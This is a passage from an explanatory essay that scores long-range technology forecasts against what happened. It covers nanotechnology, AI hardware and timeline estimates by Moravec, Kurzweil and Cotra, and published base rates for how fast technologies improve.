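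The Foresight Institute, which is not a neutral source, attributes Smalley's opposition to a fear that worries about the technology's dangers would threaten government funding. Baum also reports that Smalley thought talk of dangers put public support at risk. But Smalley had scientific objections too, and they were worth answering whatever his motives.

Drexler's explanation is plausible, since he had written in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects would never achieve molecular manufacturing. It also counts against the extrapolation, because if the date depended on whether a government started a large project, no one could have predicted it from a curve of chip sizes.

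### The three tests

Merkle's later date, 2020, was 23 years away when he wrote, so a margin of a quarter allowed him until late 2025.

| Forecast | Did the quantity change at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes's line, extended: one atom per bit by 2010–2020 | In the laboratory yes, in products no | In the laboratory yes, in products no | None stated |
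| Chip industry, 2001: 9 nm gates by 2016 | No: gates shrank about 6% a year, against 12% | No: still about 14 nm in 2026 | None stated |
| Merkle, 1997: molecular manufacturing by 2010 or 2020, if computing is to stay on schedule | No rate given for assembly | No | Partly: solar power became cheap without it |
| Kurzweil, 2003 and 2005: most technology is nanotechnology, with table-top factories and nanobots, in the 2020s | No: most machines have not shrunk 5.6-fold a decade | Not due until about 2035, with the margin | Not yet |
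| Jurvetson, 2004: silicon transistors obsolete within 25 years | No rate given | Not due until 2029, but leading chips still use them | None stated |

Merkle hoped that nanotechnology would make solar power economical by cutting the cost of cells that people already knew how to make, but ordinary factories did that instead.

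## Did the growth of computing power predict when AI would arrive?

Forecasters who extended the falling price of computing expected machines to match people sometime between about 2020 and 2050. In late 2026, that range looks much closer to the truth than what most AI researchers expected at the time. Yet only about a sixth of the recent growth in the computation behind AI comes from cheaper chips, and the rest comes from spending and better algorithms.

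Computing power is a more direct input to AI than it was to nanotechnology, because every AI program runs on chips, while shrinking chips had little to do with placing molecules. But a hardware curve doesn't directly predict intelligence, so each forecaster needed a way to convert one into the other, and all of them based the conversion on the human brain.

### Counting the brain's circuits

In the 1961 essay that forecast vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982, Stine also extrapolated the growth in the number of circuits in computers. He estimated that the brain had about four billion neural circuits and thought engineers might have built as many into a computer, or into several linked computers, by 1970. He asked whether such machines would think but didn't forecast that they would.

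Computers were far from this in 1970. Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so four billion would have taken about 1.7 million of those chips. Single chips reached four billion around 2012, but computers still couldn't hold a conversation. Stine also greatly underestimated the complexity of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections between them.

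### From a retina to a date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on a piece of the brain that engineers could already imitate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement. It makes about a million of these detections ten times a second.
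2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.
4. The amount of computing that $1,000 buys has risen steadily since 1900, so extending that curve to 10¹⁴ gives the year.

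AI researchers in 1998 typically had machines that ran 500 million instructions a second, so the goal was nearly 18 doublings away. Computers would reach it in about 2016 if their power kept doubling every year, as Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or in 2033 if it doubled every two years. He expected home computers to reach it before 2030.

Moravec used chess to check the conversion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second when playing chess, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency for chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency.

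Moravec forecast that the hardware for human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s, though many people remember this as his date for the AI itself. He compared AI to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048.

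He had also moved his date several times, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes.

| When | Computing needed, per second | Size of the project | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion operations | A few billion dollars, on the scale of the Apollo programme | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 20 years later |
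| Late 1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain rose a hundredfold, but the budget fell more than a millionfold, and the budget moved the date more.

Both of Moravec's later hardware forecasts came true, at least for speed. By 2017 a single $700 graphics card could do 11 trillion operations a second. In 2025 Nvidia released one that did about 105 trillion, at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. But Moravec also expected a brain to need 100 million megabytes of memory, and the 2025 card has 32,000. The amount of working memory he specified would still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

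### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

Kurzweil counted connections instead of scaling up a retina:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the brain in 2019, as quoted in Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019). The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *'Human' machines*, gives 2020 to 2025 for a $1,000 computer. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives about 2020 in one place and 2023 in another.

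He argued that even if an estimate of the brain's computing power were wrong by orders of magnitude, the date would shift by only a few years. This follows from his formula, in which computing per dollar more than doubles every year by 2023, so a 200-fold error shifts the date by about seven years. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, the same error shifts it by 13 years.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast missed by a lot. He predicted that in 2019, $4,000 in 1999 money would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at about 20 quadrillion calculations a second. That sum was worth about $6,000 in 2019 and bought five of the fastest consumer graphics cards, which together did about 67 trillion calculations a second, 300 times too few. In a later talk, according to Coconote's transcript, Kurzweil said that a dollar buys 65 billion calculations a second. For $1,000 that is 65 trillion,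 again about 300 times short. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which closes part of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, $1,000 in 1999 money would buy Kurzweil's estimate of a brain's computing power in about 2038.

Kurzweil's forecast missed because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements, quotes him as saying that computing per dollar has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months, so computing did grow exponentially over the whole period, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* identifies another miss. Kurzweil's 2005 book,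 *The Singularity Is Near*, projected processor clock speeds to 2016 along an exponential trend that had already broken down in 2004.

In the same book Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from copying the brain's design, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never converted this progress into a date, so his argument didn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

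The AI systems that now converse like people learned mostly from text, without detailed scans of the human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but nobody has come close to mapping a human one.

### Cotra's estimate of training

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a cheap computer could run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked instead when somebody could afford to train one, which takes far more computation. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed would have needed nearly 800 years to perform them.

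Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Epoch AI's guide to her report lists six "biological anchors", which are guesses at how much computation it would take to train such software with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Typical estimate (operations) | Weight |
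|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network the size of a brain, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | As above, with tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | As above, with tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
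| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% probability to the possibility that all her estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI were too low. She then assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. These assumptions gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050.

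In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now counted less capable AI as transformative, because she thought AI that could automate AI research would soon lead to the rest. She also thought training on short tasks might be enough, and progress had been faster than she expected. Her earlier forecast, like Kurzweil's solar forecast, had begun from a wrong starting point. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times more computation than she had assumed, an error equal to about eight years of improvement at her projected rate.

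### How close AI was in late 2026

By late 2026 AI could do much of what people do at a computer, though far less of what they do with their hands. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked people to chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program, and say which was which. The participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews and remains unsettled.

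AI can also do long pieces of work. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models complete half of its software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes models finishing very large software projects when the results are easy to check.

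Machine abilities have therefore advanced about as fast as Moravec expected, but in a different order. He ranked social interaction among the hardest skills for machines, alongside movement and hand-eye coordination, yet machines learned to hold good conversations before they could do most household chores. The faster economic growth that Cotra expected from transformative AI has not followed; the world economy still grows about 3% a year.

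### They beat most experts

Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and suggested a few centuries instead. Kurzweil says that his 1999 forecast led Stanford to hold a conference in 2000, and that most of the experts there expected human-level AI to take about a hundred years. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared estimates of the brain's computing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil did, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033.

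These forecasters were also right that AI had disappointed because its computers were too slow. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were powerful enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 AI researchers had been limited to machines that ran about a million instructions a second, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. After 1990 researchers got faster machines, and programs soon learned to read print, recognise speech and steer cars.

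Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, fits Moravec's account. Epoch AI notes that many of its algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power. Moravec also expected companies to process large training sets on supercomputers at the factory and copy the results into many smaller machines.

### Where they were lucky

Moravec's date depended on his assumption that nobody would use an expensive computer for AI. He asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so he based his forecast on when a fast enough computer would cost $1,000. But he also expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, so a forecaster using his method who thought companies would pay for them would have predicted human-level AI by about 2008.

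OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, because one trained model can serve hundreds of millions of people. Moravec had noted that robots' learning can be copied, but he didn't allow for this when he estimated how much people would spend on AI. He underestimated both that spending and the computation AI would need, and the two errors partly cancelled. Kurzweil's errors also partly cancelled. He predicted a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain. That is still many years away, but the ability he expected from it is arriving roughly on time, in large data centres.

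The estimates of the brain's computing power had little support. Moravec's went from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Kurzweil's was 2 × 10¹⁶. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for training covered 13 orders of magnitude, a range that would take 33 years to cross at the growth rate she assumed but about 13 years at the rate measured since. When growth is fast, even a poor estimate of the requirement can give a tolerable date.

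Cotra's method was much more careful than Kurzweil's, but her date now looks worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, on which she said she had spent the least time. She relied on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tests than on general abilities. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task.

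Another critic, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, none has so far. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Chips turned out to matter less than he suggested, but he had also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms was weak.

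### How much the chip curve explains

AI like today's wasn't possible in the 1990s because computation was too expensive. A dollar bought roughly 100,000 times more computation in 2022 than in 1998. Training GPT-4 at 1998 prices would have cost more than $10 trillion, about as much as the American economy produced that year.

Gains in computing per dollar explain much less of the progress in AI since 2010. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown 10 billion-fold over that period. If computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it grew only about 28-fold in the same years.

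A similar split holds for more recent growth. According to Epoch AI figures given in Astral Codex Ten, physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and multiplying that by 3 for better algorithms gives the growth in "effective" computation. Dividing 3.6 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar leaves about 2.4-fold for higher spending and longer training runs.

| Source of growth | Cotra's assumption from 2025 | Measured, per year | Share of measured growth |
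|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| Spending and longer training runs | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 37% |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 46% |
| Together | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Falling chip prices alone would have taken about six years to produce the gain that AI developers made in one. Data centres show the effect of spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months after August 2024, while computing per dollar doubled every 20 months.

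The split is rough, because the measurements cover slightly different years and algorithmic progress is hard to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of running a model with a given ability falls by about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test. The factors also affect one another. Companies would probably have spent less if chips had not kept improving, and researchers found many of the better algorithms by running large experiments.

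A forecaster in 2020 who knew the future price of chips exactly would still have known little about when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's measured rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to about 2030. Most of that shift came from the rates for spending and algorithmic progress.

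### The three tests

Kurzweil made his 2029 forecast 30 years ahead, so with a margin of a quarter it can't fail before about 2036.

| Forecast | Did computing grow at the forecast rate? | Did the level arrive on time? | Did the consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stine, 1961: four billion circuits by 1970 | No | No: single chips got there around 2012 | None stated |
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | No: it grew faster | Yes: by 2017 | Partly: AI matches people at many tasks |
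| Moravec, 1998: 100 trillion for $1,000 before 2030, and machines matching people at everything by about 2048 | Yes, for speed | Yes for speed, no for memory | Not due, but well under way |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005: a cheap computer matches a brain in about 2019–2023, and human-level conversation by 2029 | No: about 50% a year, against more than 100% | No: about 300 times short | Close: programs pass short Turing tests |
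| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI by about 2050 | No: effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, against 2.5-fold | Not due, but probably much too late | Not yet: economic growth has not sped up |

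## How often have such forecasts come true?

No published study appears to have scored forecasts that use one technology's growth curve to predict another's, so their exact success rate is unknown. The cases from aircraft to AI give a rough idea. They include 22 such forecasts, 17 of which had a checkable growth rate, and only three of those got the rate right to within 25%. These few hand-picked cases can't settle the question, so it helps to know how fast technologies in general improve, how well a technology's own past predicts its future, and how often old forecasts of other kinds came true.

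Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for studies of forecast accuracy and found few, of which only a small fraction concerned technology. Most of those looked three to five years ahead, which is too short for a wrong growth rate to cause much error. The performance-curve models that Lafond reviews in *Forecasting Technological Progress* extend a technology's own trend. Missing data probably explain part of the gap in evidence on borrowed curves. In 1971 the National Materials Advisory Board found that reliable records over time often didn't exist even for mature technologies, and testing a borrowed curve requires records for two technologies.

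### Few technologies improve as fast as chips

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil collected examples of slow technical improvement in IEEE Spectrum. American corn yields have risen 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Most of his rates lie between 1.5% and 3% a year, so doubling takes 23 to 47 years, compared with two years at the 41% annual rate of Moore's law.

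Smil chose his examples to make a point, and several of them are efficiencies with a physical ceiling. Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues took a wider sample and measured 28 "domains", each a set of products that do one job using one body of knowledge. Their rates ran from about 3% to 65% a year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, then estimated rates for 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of the American patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They worked in four steps:

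1. They put patents in the same domain if examiners had filed them under the same pair of classes, one from the American system and one from the international system.
2. They calculated how central each patent was, meaning how often it lay on the chains of citations that connect other patents.
3. They fitted a formula to 30 technologies whose rates researchers had measured directly, because technologies with central patents tended to improve faster.
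4. They applied the formula to every domain.

The formula, before a correction for averaging, is:

rate ≈ e^(6.22X − 4.97)

X is the average centrality of a domain's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. An X of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues give for chips means doubling every 1.9 years.

Only 201 of the 1,757 domains, or 11%, improved faster than chips. Nearly 83% improved at less than 25% a year, and more than 60% at less than 12.5%. The fast domains were concentrated in computing and communications, where 106 of 174 improved faster than chips, compared with about 6% of all the others. In the final version of the study, as reported in MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the top rate is 216% instead of 229%, but the share of domains improving at less than 25% a year is still more than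 80%.

| Technology | Rate per year | Doubling time | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam turbogenerator efficiency | 1.5% | 47 years | Smil |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 2.5% | 28 years | Smil |
| Drugs (largest domain) | 7.1% | 10 years | Singh and colleagues |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years | Singh and colleagues |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years | Singh and colleagues |
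| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years | Singh and colleagues |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years | Singh and colleagues |
| Network management software | 228.8% | 4 months | Singh and colleagues |

The estimates for individual domains are somewhat doubtful. Singh and colleagues estimate that combustion engines improve by 14% a year, while Smil puts the improvement in cars' fuel economy at 2.5%. Both can be right, because an engine can become cheaper, lighter and more powerful without using much less fuel. But a forecaster would get very different answers from the two figures. The formula also gives magnetic storage only 19.5% a year, although the price of hard disks fell much faster for two decades. The software estimates are the least certain, because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods.

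Direct measurements of cost support the same conclusion. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Of the 53 left, five became at least 30% cheaper each year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. The other 48 became between 1% and 11% cheaper each year. Most of the 48 are industrial chemicals, so the sample is lopsided, but it also includes solar panels, wind turbines, cars and beer.

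A forecaster can use collections like these as a reference class, a set of similar past cases, to find a base rate, which is how often something happened in that set. To pass the first of the three tests, a technology forecast to improve like chips has to improve by about 27% to 46% a year. Roughly 10% of domains fall in that range in the distribution that Singh and colleagues fitted to their estimates. Someone who picked a technology at random and predicted "a Moore's law" for it would therefore be right about one time in ten. Real forecasters should do somewhat better, because they usually pick technologies that are already improving quickly.

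### A technology's own past is a better guide

Researchers test trend forecasts by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this, and Nagy and colleagues used it to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

They scored each forecast by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and actual cost, then the square root. This score started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 with each year ahead, which means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and his co-authors found that when one of the two laws gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar error in the same direction.

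Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the size of error to expect in advance. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and K is the typical size of the shocks. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is:

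K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the shocks, which accumulate because a bad year is not followed by any automatic recovery. The second, τ²/m, comes from the forecaster's error in estimating μ, which does more damage each year the forecast runs. With only 5 years of data and a 20-year forecast, the bracket equals 100. With 33 years of data it falls to 32, so the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is a little over half as large. (When K also comes from a short record, the expected error is somewhat larger.)

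Farmer and Lafond used solar panels as an example. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10) with shocks of about 15% (K = 0.15) over 33 yearly changes. To forecast 2030, 17 years ahead:

- The central forecast is 82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about 15 cents.
- The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, so the typical error is 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.1.
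- The price should therefore have about a two-in-three chance of falling between 7 and 32 cents.

This range was too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because good and bad years tend to cluster. Allowing for that widens the solar range to between 5 and 42 cents, and leaves about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The central forecast for 2019 was 45 cents, and Our World in Data puts the actual price that year at 38 cents.

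Transistors were getting cheaper at a μ of −0.50. If a forecaster had borrowed that rate for solar panels in 2013, the same calculation would have given about 4 cents per watt for 2019, roughly a ninth of the actual price, and about a sixtieth of a cent for 2030. Anyone could have seen from solar's own record in 2013 that the 2030 price was practically impossible.

The model also implies that the first test is hard to pass. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 had extended solar's own trend to 2030, using all the data. To pass, the average yearly fall in cost would have to be between 7.5% and 12.5%, and under the model the chance of that is only about one in three. For transistors the chance of passing is about four in five. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, but the shocks to transistor costs were small relative to their rapid trend. A forecast of computing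 from its own past should therefore pass more often than a forecast of solar panels, even if the forecasters are equally competent.

Trend forecasts have erred in both directions. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data improved slightly more slowly than the model predicted. But when Meng and colleagues compared expert judgement with Moore's-law and Wright's-law models on six energy technologies in 2021, all the methods predicted slower cost reductions than occurred, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Farmer and Lafond also used the complete record to decide which 13 technologies to leave out. A forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would stop falling, so real forecasts would probably do a little worse than theirs.

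### Old forecasts did best on computing

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

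About 45% of the forecasts passed. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

The list's authors seem to have expected much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true. He calls them hugely overconfident, though he admits the book is ambiguous and many forecasts were too vague to judge easily.

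Few of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were based on another technology's growth curve, but the pattern of their mistakes is relevant to forecasts that are. The economist John Kay looked back at their book and concluded that someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where the same method would have predicted too little. Using electronics as the model for other fields would have made the overestimates worse.

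Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, among them a US Army study, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statistical tests suggested that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

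The average score of 0.76 makes the forecasts look much more accurate than they were. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale, or used one experimentally, even if it was neither common nor useful. But they also rewrote cautious forecasts, such as those that depended on further research, as definite predictions, which could have lowered the forecasters' scores.

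Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, applied a stricter rule. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, which is close to the 25% margin in the second test. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Most of the difference between 76% and 14% probably comes from the rules. Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by a certain date, so one that arrived ten years early would succeed under their rule and fail under Fye's.

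The closest thing to a success rate for such forecasts comes from a blog post in which Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Ray Kurzweil with 127 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu graded the list that the article cited and got 7%. A gap that large must come mostly from how generously each grader read vague statements, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

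Luu says Kurzweil's forecasts failed because he assumed exponential or faster growth in nearly every field and rounded the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. He found that more accurate predictors had deep knowledge of one field and learned from their mistakes. But he chose those predictors from memory, because every futurist in his original sample did badly, and he warns that this could have biased the comparison.

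### More analogies may help

A borrowed curve is a forecast by analogy, usually from a single case that the forecaster already had in mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined procedure. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as follows:

1. An administrator writes an accurate description of the situation and, if possible, lists the ways it could turn out.
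2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The experts rate the similarity of each analogy and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

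Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions that people made in eight real conflicts. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who did not, which is little better than chance. Accuracy with structured analogies rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

These results concern conflicts, not technology. A conflict can have a short list of possible outcomes, while a growth rate can take any value, so nobody should expect the percentages to carry over. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, report that structured analogies cut errors by 48% on average over five comparisons, but Green and Armstrong developed the method themselves. Still, the procedure guards against an obvious weakness of same-rate analogies, because an expert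 who had to list several technologies before choosing one would find it harder to consider only computer chips.

Armstrong and colleagues also advise forecasters to be more conservative about a trend when they look further ahead than their data go back. Their evidence is a single comparison, in which the more conservative forecasts had a 43% smaller error. The advice agrees with the random-walk formula, in which the τ²/m term exceeds the τ term once the forecast is longer than the record.

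### Counting the cases

The cases from aircraft to AI include 30 forecasts, each judged on the three tests. In eight of them, the forecaster extended a technology's own trend or set a target. The table sorts the other 22 by how the forecaster borrowed from another technology. "Partly" covers forecasts that held for a while, were borderline, or came true in one respect but not another. The table omits verdicts that can't be given because the forecast had no rate, date or stated consequence, or isn't due yet.

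| Kind of borrowing | Forecasts | Growth rate right? | Level on time? | Consequence followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-rate analogy | 5: fusion; Gore on solar; Gen9 on genes; Kurzweil on medicine and on nanotechnology | 0 yes, 1 partly, 4 no | 0 yes, 0 partly, 1 no | 0 yes, 0 partly, 2 no |
| Lead-lag forecast | 2: Mach 2 and Mach 2.7 airliners | 0 yes, 1 partly, 1 no | 0 yes, 1 partly, 1 no | 0 yes, 0 partly, 2 no |
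| Envelope curve | 6: US Air Force and Stine on speed; Ayres and Fermi on accelerators; Merkle on molecular manufacturing; Jurvetson on molecular circuits | 2 yes, 0 partly, 1 no | 2 yes, 0 partly, 3 no | 0 yes, 2 partly, 1 no |
| Input-to-outcome inference | 6: Wakelin, and Collins and McKusick, on genomes; Moravec (twice), Kurzweil and Cotra on AI | 1 yes, 0 partly, 3 no | 1 yes, 2 partly, 2 no | 0 yes, 4 partly, 0 no |
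| Borrowed learning rate | 3: electrolysers; green hydrogen; air capture | 0 yes, 0 partly, 3 no | 0 yes, 0 partly, 1 no | 0 yes, 0 partly, 1 no |
| **All borrowed forecasts** | **22** | **3 yes, 2 partly, 12 no** | **3 yes, 3 partly, 8 no** | **0 yes, 6 partly, 6 no** |
| Nothing borrowed | 8: two battery targets; Kurzweil, Naam and the International Energy Agency on solar; Keyes on atoms per bit; the 2001 chip roadmap; Stine on computer circuits | 1 yes, 1 partly, 6 no | 2 yes, 1 partly, 5 no | 2 yes, 1 partly, 1 no |

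Of the borrowed forecasts, 3 of 17 got the growth rate right and 3 of 14 got the date right. The predicted consequence fully followed in none of 12 cases. Counting every "partly" as a success raises the figures to 5 of 17, 6 of 14 and 6 of 12. No borrowed forecast passed all three tests.

The few forecasts that succeeded each extended the curve of one family of machines. Ayres's and Fermi's forecasts for accelerators and Moravec's 1998 forecast for computers passed the test on growth rate. The Air Force's forecast for vehicles, Ayres's for accelerators and Moravec's earlier one for computers passed the test on date. Ten forecasts applied a growth rate, a delay or a learning rate from one technology to a different one, and none of them passed either test outright.

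Ten of the 12 forecasts that got the growth rate wrong predicted faster progress than happened. The exceptions were Moravec's earlier forecast and Cotra's, both about computing.

Input-to-outcome inferences have the best record on consequences, which is surprising given their extra risk. All four that can be judged came partly true. One reason is that a broad forecast can easily count as partly true. Collins and McKusick, for example, made several predictions about medicine, so some were likely to succeed.

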